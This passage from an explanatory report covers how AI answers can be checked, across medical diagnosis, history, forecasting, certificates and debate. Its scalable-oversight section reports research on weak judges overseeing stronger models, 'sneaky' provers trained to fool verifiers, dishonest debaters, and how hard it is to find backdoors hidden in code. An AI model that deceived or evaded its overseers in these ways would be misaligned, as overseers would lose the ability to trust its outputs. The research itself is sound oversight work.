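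Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. One of them argues against the leading diagnosis and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. The last column below divides the average cost by the share of correct diagnoses:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
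| OpenAI's o3 on its own | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

Running the model cost about 15 cents a case, so even in the cheapest AI configuration, the tests and visits cost about 16,000 times as much. The last few correct diagnoses were by far the most expensive. Using several panels instead of one panel with a budget raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and cost $4,788 more per case, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis.

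A good question can replace an expensive test. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used on its own, o3 treated an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's questions covered hand sanitiser, and a targeted test confirmed the answer, at a total cost of $795.

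The comparison with physicians is unfair in some ways, because they were all generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and they couldn't search the web or consult colleagues. More seriously, the study couldn't measure false alarms, because none of the cases described a healthy patient. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people with a common symptom have a serious disease. A system that catches 9 of them and wrongly suspects 5% of the others would send about 50 people without such a disease for further tests. A peer-reviewed version of the study used two sets of cases but still no real patients, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

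Later work suggests that models can learn to choose tests more economically. *MedAction* (2026) trained a model for diagnosis and compared it with o3-mini on 100 hard cases, using American Medicare prices. The trained model was right in 70% of cases at $1,011 per case, and o3-mini in 62% at $1,162. *CDPR* (2026) trains a model to take cost into account, using 23,377 real hospital records with a price for each examination. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) argues that clinicians would find Microsoft's approach hard to audit because the system can request any test in its own words. The paper's own model chooses from a fixed list of types of evidence.

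Without such training or instructions, models tend to recommend too many tests and referrals. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, those recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. An AI answer that costs a few cents can therefore lead a hospital to spend thousands of dollars on checking.

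### Should AI advice have to pass a trial?

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models aren't yet safe to make clinical decisions alone. Benchmarks give them complete histories written by experts, whereas a real patient may be frightened and unable to describe the problem clearly. The most dangerous answer is a plausible one that ends the search before anyone has ruled out a serious disease. The paper also cites a study of sixteen Kenyan clinics in which AI gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed it at least partly in 59% of those cases, which fits the experiments on overreliance described earlier. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result, but this is weak evidence that the advice was safe, because most patients recover anyway.

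But much ordinary medical advice has never passed a trial either. Doctors suppressed extra heartbeats before CAST tested whether this saved lives, and guidelines later warned against flecainide for patients who had not been studied in any trial. Patients also need care while researchers collect evidence. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich OECD countries. For many patients, the alternative to AI-assisted care is a clinical officer working alone, not a specialist who follows the best evidence.

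This is a good reason not to hold AI to a standard its alternatives don't meet, but it doesn't justify skipping trials, because CAST showed that untested ordinary advice was killing people. A model can also repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas individual doctors' mistakes vary more.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. If a model recommends a treatment that has already passed a trial, the doctor has to check that the model has described the evidence correctly and that the patient resembles the people in the trial, but nobody has to repeat the trial. If a model recommends a new treatment because it improves a measurement, only a trial can establish that patients benefit.

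The evidence supports careful use, with continued monitoring, of tools like AI Consult that comment while a clinician decides. AI Consult costs little, and physicians judged that it improved diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts from the trial as safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But nobody has shown that the tool makes patients healthier, and the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

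There is much less evidence on AI that deals with patients directly. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%, and the study had no comparison group.

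## How can historical and strategic claims be checked when events cannot be rerun?

Many claims about history and strategy contain parts that people can check, sometimes within a minute, even though the events can't be rerun. Historians can't repeat the summer of 1914 with a different German chancellor, and a government that goes to war never learns what would have happened if it hadn't.

Suppose a student asks an AI model why the First World War began. The reply might contain these four claims:

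| Claim | Check | Time | What remains uncertain after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914 | Look it up in a reference book | A minute | Almost nothing |
| The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected Britain to stay out | Read his letters and other people's reports of what he said | Days, for a historian who reads German | Whether he wrote and said what he believed |
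| Germany's leaders wanted a European war | Compare all the evidence with what rival explanations predict | Years | Which explanation is right, after a century of argument |
| An earlier British warning would have prevented the war | None, because nobody can observe a 1914 with the warning | Never | |

The declaration of war is recorded in a document, and so many people saw and copied it that a wrong date would stand out. Historians can't observe Bethmann Hollweg's expectations directly, so they have to infer them from the evidence that survives. A claim about causes is harder still to check, because it also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

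### How historians test an explanation

Historians use "source criticism" to judge how far to trust a source. They begin with its provenance, or where it came from and who has had it since. Historians often quote the diary of Kurt Riezler, an adviser to Bethmann Hollweg, on the chancellor's thinking in July 1914. The entries for those weeks are on loose sheets, unlike the notebooks he used later, and some historians suspect that he rewrote those entries after the war. A student who finds a quotation in the published diary still has not confirmed that Riezler wrote it in July 1914.

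Historians also look for independent sources. Ten books that all rely on Riezler's diary for a claim count as one source. Readers can easily miss this when an AI answer includes the phrase "most historians agree" without naming the historians' sources. Asking three models doesn't provide three independent sources either, because the models were trained on many of the same books.

Historians also ask who had a reason to lie. The Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept responsibility for the war's damage, so when the German government published forty volumes of diplomatic papers in the 1920s, it had a strong motive to choose documents that made it look innocent. Other governments had left out or altered embarrassing papers in the collections they published in 1914. Historians give more weight to admissions that harm the person making them, and to private letters that the writer expected only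 the recipient to read.

Finally, historians consider what a rival explanation predicts. In 1961 Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had sought the First World War as a route to world power. One of his best-known pieces of evidence is a memorandum of 9 September 1914 listing the gains Bethmann Hollweg's government hoped for. But the war was already five weeks old, and a government that had stumbled into it might also draw up demands once it expected to win. If such a memorandum had a 90% chance of existing under Fischer's explanation and a 70% chance under the rival one, finding it would raise the probability that Fischer was right from 50% to only 56%. A similar list from before the war would be much stronger evidence, because the rival explanation gives little reason to expect one.

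A student can do some of this in less than an hour:

| Step | What the student can do cheaply | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Find the evidence | Ask the model which document each claim rests on and look it up, since models also invent archive records | Searching unpublished papers |
| Check provenance | Read the introduction to the published edition | Examining the original paper and handwriting |
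| Check independence | See whether the books cited rely on the same document | Tracing how a story spread between witnesses |
| Look for motives to lie | Find out who wrote the document, when and for whom | Knowing what the author left out |
| Compare explanations | Ask for the main rival account and the evidence against each | Judging how likely that evidence is under each account |

Specialists often rely on material that an AI model can't reach. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) examines historical passages that people and AI models had labelled differently. Choosing the right label required context from outside the passage. Much of that kind of material exists only on paper, and some of the scholarship that explains it is behind paywalls.

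### How well do models know history?

*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, reports one of the first expert-level tests of AI models' knowledge of history. The researchers tested seven models in August 2024, using a databank of 36,000 facts about more than 600 past societies. For each question, the model had to judge whether a society had some feature, such as writing, in a given period, by choosing "present", "absent", "inferred present" or "inferred absent". "Inferred" means that historians have only indirect evidence.

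GPT-4 Turbo did best on Hauser and colleagues' four-choice history test, with 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models mostly didn't know the facts. The format doesn't explain the low score, because the same model had scored 95.8% on a four-choice test of high-school world history. The difficulty of telling direct from indirect evidence doesn't explain it either. When Hauser and colleagues used only the questions whose answer was plainly "present" or "absent", the best score was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

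Those models are now more than two years old. Three other tests give very different impressions of how well models do history:

| Test | What the model had to do | Best AI score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish school-leaving exam, 2026 | Answer short questions about sources and write essays | 96.6% | 44.1% for the average student |
| ProHist-Bench, 2026 | Write answers that historians' marking criteria could assess | 28% | Historians with books did much better on terms and facts |
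| HistBench | Answer questions about manuscripts, images and texts in 29 languages | 28.5% | 18.6% for GPT-4o with web search |

A high score on the school exam can hide complete failure on some questions. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three years of papers and examined the questions on which models scored nothing. One required putting documents in chronological order. Six of the eight models consistently ordered the documents by the period they described rather than by when they were written. By that method, a 1900 book about ancient Rome would come before an 1850 newspaper.

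When an essay topic called for an argument against the thesis in the question, GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it two thirds of the time. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right one. Anyone who used the marks as evidence of historical judgement would have accepted nearly all of the faulty essays.

ProHist-Bench has stricter marking. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 400 questions about the examinations that selected officials in imperial China for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. The best of 18 models scored 28%, and a prompt that asked for professional answers raised the top score to 36%. Models were worst at integrating different viewpoints, which includes reconciling conflicting records. No model met more than 23% of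 the criteria for this, and most met no more than 12%.

Gao and colleagues also tested about twenty history professors and doctoral students. The best models were competitive with them on reasoning questions, but were far behind historians with access to books at explaining terms and stating facts. Wrong facts are among the easiest historical errors to find, so the low scores are less of a problem for readers than they appear. The models in this test date from 2025, so today's models probably do better.

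Access to sources also matters. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* describes HistBench, a set of 414 history questions, and an AI agent with tools for reading manuscripts, translating and searching archives. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, scored about ten percentage points higher than GPT-4o with ordinary web search.

Multiple-choice tests don't measure most of source criticism. The options include the right answer, so a model can pick it out without finding a document, detecting that two witnesses copied each other or flagging a possible forgery. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that performance fell sharply from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

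Open-ended tests tend to leave out the historical claims that are hardest to check. ProHist-Bench, for example, discarded questions so contested that its historians couldn't write stable marking criteria. The effort of marking may also help explain why Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, has only 16 history questions but more than 1,200 in mathematics, as the newsletter Humane Ingenuity points out.

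### Which forecasts ever get an outcome?

Strategic claims are mostly about the future, so there may be no documents to consult. "The ceasefire will hold until 1 March" can be checked against events within a few months. "This alliance will deter an attack for twenty years" can be too, but only long after a government has to decide whether to join. "Without the alliance, there would have been an attack" can never be checked against events, because the alliance did exist.

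Conditional forecasts are harder to check than they look. "If the opposition wins the election, there will be a recession" can be checked only if the opposition wins. Even then, a recession wouldn't show whether the victory caused it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that a weak economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the election. The forecast would then come true even if the opposition's policies did no harm.

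### Scoring forecasts

A single outcome says little about a forecast that gives a probability. If a model gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of holding and it collapses, 70% may still have been a sensible estimate. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For three forecasts:

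| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ceasefire holds until March | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| The government falls by June | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| The price of oil doubles by December | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The Brier score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.137. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

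Building a track record takes a long time. Suppose one forecaster's yes-or-no predictions are right 70% of the time and another's are right 80% of the time. The number of resolved questions each needs before a test can reliably tell them apart is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. An analyst who has ten predictions resolve each year would need 29 years to collect enough of them.

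Fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones and tend to get the same ones wrong. If exactly one of them is right on only 14% of the questions, about 110 questions are enough. But 290 predictions about one war provide much less evidence than 290 about unrelated events, because a single surprise could make most of them wrong.

### What Tetlock found about experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. On average, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They were hardly better at forecasting in their own specialities than well-informed outsiders. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves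 more.

Experts who had been wrong often defended themselves with claims that nobody could check, such as that their prediction had almost come true, or would have if not for some unlucky event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, also describes subject experts as often poor forecasters in their own field.

When the outcome of an AI's forecast won't be known for years, people usually ask an expert to check it instead. A specialist on Iran can tell a reader whether a model has described the Iranian constitution correctly, but Tetlock's results give much less reason to pay the same specialist to judge the model's forecast of who will be in power in five years.

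In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock found people who did consistently well and called them superforecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an AI at superforecaster level would not predict everything correctly. Recent studies use "superforecaster" for the combined forecast of a group of experienced forecasters.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

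AI models are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the two on questions from prediction markets and questions generated from data such as share prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in an earlier round the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute later projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that models would catch up in November 2026.

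AI systems probably caught up with superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

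Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared the latest AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges that the statistical adjustment it uses for this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, points out that forecasters on ForecastBench receive the current market price with each market question, and that this price already combines many people's forecasts. By August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. A good score on these questions is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would do on questions about a company's private plans, which have no market price to start from.

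The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and ten leading bots answer the same questions at the same time. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
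| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in an open contest on the same site in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots.

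The Metaculus results also show that one season settles little. The spring comparison had 99 questions, and the bots' true score could plausibly have been anywhere from −4.87 to 2.37. Halving that range would take about 400 questions, or four seasons. That is more than a year, and by then most of the bots would be running on newer models. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so a count of wins would have overstated the professionals' lead.

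Forecasters with a good record on one subject may be less reliable on another. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, Alpöge, working with Claude, solved one of the seven with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier. One surprise like this could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a flaw in how the forecasters judge this subject.

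Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, whereas an AI model can answer almost at once. This makes forecasts much cheaper to produce, but people must still wait just as long to see whether they were right.

### Checking whether forecasts agree with each other

A user can look for contradictions in a model's forecasts without waiting for the outcome. If a model gives a candidate a 20% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 30% chance of winning by at least five, the estimates contradict each other, because anyone who wins by five has also won by one. If it gives a war a 70% chance of starting this year and a 50% chance of not starting, the two add up to 120%. At least one of them must be wrong by ten percentage points or more, but the user can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

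Forecasts that agree with each other can still be bad. A model that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance never contradicts itself on such pairs, and it is no help to anyone. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways of removing contradictions from an AI system's forecasts:

| Method | Change in contradictions | Change in Brier score |
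|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts | Removed all of them | 4.0% worse |
| Adjust the numbers to a nearby consistent set | Removed all of them | 2.8% better |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | Reduced them by 82–90% | 9.3% better |

The method that left some contradictions in place produced the most accurate forecasts. Without the reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, probably because the reasoning helps show which of two conflicting forecasts has better evidence.

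### Testing on the past

Backtesting means asking a model to forecast events that have already happened. Researchers can test a model on 290 questions whose outcomes are known in an afternoon, instead of waiting years for new questions to resolve. But the model may have information about the outcomes, either from news reports in its training data or from a web search during the test. This problem is called leakage.

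A little leakage can make a model look much better. If a model is right 70% of the time when it has no access to the outcome, but the outcomes of one in five test questions have leaked to it, it will score 76%. That six-point gain is more than half the difference between the two forecasters in the track-record calculation.

Yuan and colleagues reduced this risk by testing only on questions from May to July 2026, after the release of the model they had trained. They also limited web searches to articles published before each question. Such filters can still let later information through, since a website may update an article without changing its date. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a stricter approach of using only questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. That rules out leakage, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes again.

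Even a backtest with no leakage measures a model's forecasting only under past conditions. It could show that the model would have predicted most elections in recent years, but it would be weak evidence of how well the model can forecast the first war in which both sides rely on autonomous weapons.

### Rerunning a game instead of the world

Unlike a war, a strategy game can be rerun. Alexander describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that uses *Freeciv*, a free computer game in which players build and defend civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times. The results show how much that decision changed the chance of an outcome such as a war, which gives researchers a ground truth for checking an AI model's claims about cause and effect.

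The project could show whether models confuse "wars are more common after this decision" with "this decision causes wars", but it can't show that a model understands real governments, which have far more options than players of a game. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

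### Breaking a strategy into premises

A claim that nobody can check as a whole may rest on premises that people can check. The claim that an earlier British warning would have prevented the First World War needs at least four:

1. Germany's leaders expected Britain to stay out.
2. They would have believed a warning that it wouldn't.
3. They would then have tried to restrain their ally, Austria-Hungary.
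4. Austria-Hungary would have listened.

Letters and diplomatic reports are direct evidence about the first premise. The others can be partly tested because the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, did warn the German ambassador on 29 July 1914. That night Bethmann Hollweg urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, but Austria-Hungary continued its war against Serbia. This supports the second and third premises and counts against the fourth. However, Austria-Hungary had declared war the day before, and it might have listened to Germany a week earlier.

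Listing the premises also shows how uncertain the conclusion is. If each one has an 80% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. An AI model can write such a list in seconds, and finding one false premise may be enough to reject a plan. But checking every premise doesn't establish that the plan will work, because the list may leave out the most important one. A company could confirm the size of a new market and the cost of entering it, and still fail because nobody had considered how its largest competitor would respond.

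### Listening to opposed advisers

Another way to find a missing premise is to have somebody argue the other side. In October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy's advisers split into groups. One group wrote a case for a naval blockade and another for air strikes, then they exchanged papers and criticised each other's plans. A user can do something similar for a few cents by asking one AI model to defend a strategy and another to attack it.

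Having advisers argue opposing sides can bring out weak assumptions and evidence that one side has left out. It is less useful for deciding who is right, because the more persuasive adviser may have the worse plan. It also can't supply a fact that neither side has. Kennedy's advisers didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they could have used against an American invasion. American officials from the time learned this only in 1992.

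## How can the cost of checking be lowered?

Kennedy's advisers did some of his checking by looking for weak points in each other's plans. Most ways to reduce the effort of checking also move work from the person who needs the answer to whoever produced it or to another machine.

### Answers that come with a certificate

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer, which users can check instead of trusting the program. The computer scientists Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to favour this approach after a mistake in LEDA, their library of algorithms. One of its programs decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without lines crossing, and an early version wrongly answered "no" for some networks. The later version provides a plan for the drawing when it answers "yes", and when it answers "no" it identifies a part of the network that contains one of two patterns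 that can't be drawn without a crossing.

Linear programming, which finds the best plan within limits on resources, has especially neat certificates. Suppose a hospital pharmacy makes two products from the same ingredient:

| | Patients treated per batch | Hours per batch | Kilograms per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrup | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Capsules | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The pharmacy has 100 hours and 80 kg. A model recommends 20 batches of syrup and 60 of capsules, which use up both and treat 1,800 patients. That is easy to confirm, but another plan might treat more. With *x* batches of syrup and *y* of capsules, the limits are

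2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 (hours)

*x* + *y* ≤ 80 (kilograms)

The certificate consists of two numbers, 10 and 10. Multiplying each limit by its number and adding the results gives

30*x* + 20*y* ≤ 1,800

The left side is the number of patients treated, so no plan can treat more than 1,800. Mathematicians call the two numbers a dual solution. Every linear program that has a best plan also has a dual solution that confirms it, and standard software usually finds both together. A wrong pair of numbers can't make a worse plan look like the best, because the sum would no longer prove the limit.

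The certificate doesn't confirm that a batch of syrup really takes two hours. If the pharmacy can make only whole batches, the best limit that such multipliers prove may also be higher than any whole-batch plan can reach, and the software then has to rule out plans between that limit and the best one it has found.

Certificates can also be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether it is possible to colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. A list of 7,824 colours is enough to certify that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but the proof that it is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

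Some answers take little computation to check even without a certificate. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes about a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the product with about three million. His test multiplies the second table by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies the first table by the result, and compares this with the claimed product multiplied by the same random column. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes ten tests with independently chosen columns less than once in a thousand.

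### Papers written to be checked

Scientific papers rarely come with a certificate, and Ma argues that prose makes them harder to check than they need to be. A paper's author has in mind a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, and turns it into linear text that reads well. The author leaves out some assumptions because listing them would be tedious, and may put a limitation in its own paragraph near the end without saying which claims it weakens.

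Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper. It lists the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately, and records which ones support, expand or contradict others. Ma based the idea on a tool that mathematicians use to split a large theorem into small pieces before proving them in Lean, so that many people can work on it at once. Ma has built a prototype for research in general.

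For the article about the pharmacist's reorder rule, a blueprint might link the 31% fall in stock-outs to a table of results and to the assumption that nothing else changed. A reader who knew about the new stock software could go straight to that assumption and reject it. But authors who overlooked the software might not list the assumption. Ma aims for easier inspection rather than proof, because outside mathematics no kernel can determine whether evidence supports a claim.

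If the blueprint takes the author 20 hours to write and saves each careful reader two hours, it takes ten such readers to make up the time, and many papers never get that many. The author also has little reason to spend those 20 hours unless a journal requires it. An AI model could write the blueprint for a few cents, but then somebody would have to check that it matched the paper.

Breaking an answer into short steps can also let a verifier stop a wrong answer early. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A generator writes zeros and ones at random, and the only acceptable answer is all zeros. If the answer is 20 digits long, a verifier that sees only finished answers will reject about a million before one passes, while a verifier that checks each digit as it appears needs about 40 checks in total.

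The second verifier's task is harder, though, because it must determine whether an unfinished answer can still be completed correctly. Botta and colleagues also describe problems whose answers are easy to check once finished but hard to find. A perfect verifier of unfinished answers would make those problems easy to solve, so it must be hard to build. They trained an imperfect verifier to help a model write test cases for code, and it worked better when the model could also delete its last few tokens and try again.

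### Questioning a stronger prover

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether the balls were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 right answers in a row are strong evidence of a difference that the colour-blind person can't see.

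In an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests a strong prover with questions that the prover can't predict. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with polynomial time can use such a proof to check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. That includes claims about all cases, such as "this program handles every 100-bit input correctly", which have no known short certificate in general.

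The known methods reduce only the verifier's work. For the claim about 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, they could require the prover to do work for each input, which no AI model can do. The claim also has to be mathematically precise, which rules out most questions that people ask a language model.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Suppose model A gives $612,000 as the total of 1,024 invoices and model B disputes it. A then has to give a total for each half of the invoices. The judge checks that the two totals add up to $612,000, and B picks the half it disputes, which is split in the same way. After ten rounds only one invoice is in dispute, so the judge has to do ten additions and read one invoice instead of all 1,024.

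If A's total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong in every round, so B can always point to an error. If A's total is right, A can give correct totals each time and B will lose. But B has to compute the correct totals, which is the full work that the judge avoids.

Many real arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many plausible steps, so the opponent knows the claim is false but can't find the faulty step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of identifying the false one. Their guarantee holds only if small errors in those estimates don't change the conclusion, and plenty of arguments don't meet that condition.

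### What happened when people and models judged debates

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about a story that only they could read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The test was favourable to debate, because a debater could settle many points by quoting the story.

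Debate helped less when the judge could already see everything the debaters could see. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with letting the judge answer directly and found mixed results in that setting. Debate did consistently beat "consultancy", in which one model argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong.

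Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge COVID-19 claims on which many already had strong opinions. Judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. The gain was much larger for people with mainstream beliefs (15.2%) than for sceptics (4.7%), who had more beliefs to change.

It is less clear whether debate will still work as the gap in ability between judge and debater grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rated models on the Elo scale used in chess and measured how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one in four games. With a gap of 400 points, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% when it had to find a backdoor hidden in code. Debate had the highest success rate of the four, but a method that fails about half the time isn't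 enough for a decision where a mistake would be serious.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker verifier can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model to judge whether a solution was right. They then rewarded a larger "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. After each round, they retrained the small model on solutions from both provers. Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool, and people with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

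When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. But training the model for legibility as well improved its accuracy only about half as much, a loss they call the legibility tax.

Giving up some accuracy for legibility can be worthwhile. Suppose one model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and readers catch half of its errors, while a more legible model gets 850 right and readers catch 80% of its errors. Readers miss 50 errors from the first model and 30 from the second, but they have to replace 120 rejected answers from the second instead of 50. The more legible model is therefore the better choice when an undetected error is more than 3.5 times as bad as having to replace an answer.

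Having one model find the answer and another rewrite it more clearly might avoid the tax. But the rewriter could repair a faulty step without marking the change, as ChatGPT did when it translated a false proof into Lean. The training also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which prover is being helpful.

### Combining several AI verifiers

A single language model is often an unreliable verifier of another model's answers, but several together can do better, especially if the more accurate ones are given more weight. Working out which ones are more accurate normally requires answers that somebody has already checked. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Weaver that gets around this by estimating each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree.

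A simplified example shows how verifiers' accuracy can be worked out from how often they agree. Suppose verifiers A and B give the same verdict on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their mistakes are independent, and each verifier is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit these rates are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. For instance, A and B are then both right on 72% of answers and both wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%.

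In Weaver's tests, Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, wrote many candidate answers to each question, and the combined verifiers chose one. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model at the time. Scoring every candidate with many verifiers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate the combined score. The smaller model kept nearly all of the accuracy and used less than a thousandth of the computation for checking.

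For some questions, the verifiers still failed to choose a right answer when at least one candidate was right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the share of all questions where this happens the generation-verification gap. If 95% of questions have a right candidate and the verifiers choose one for 88% of all questions, the gap is seven percentage points.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use the same name for a different quantity, which is how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them by its own judgement. They found that this gain tended to grow with the computation used to train the model, but models gained almost nothing on factual questions. If a model hasn't learned when a treaty came into force, it has no more information when checking the date than when generating it.

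### When verifiers make the same mistakes

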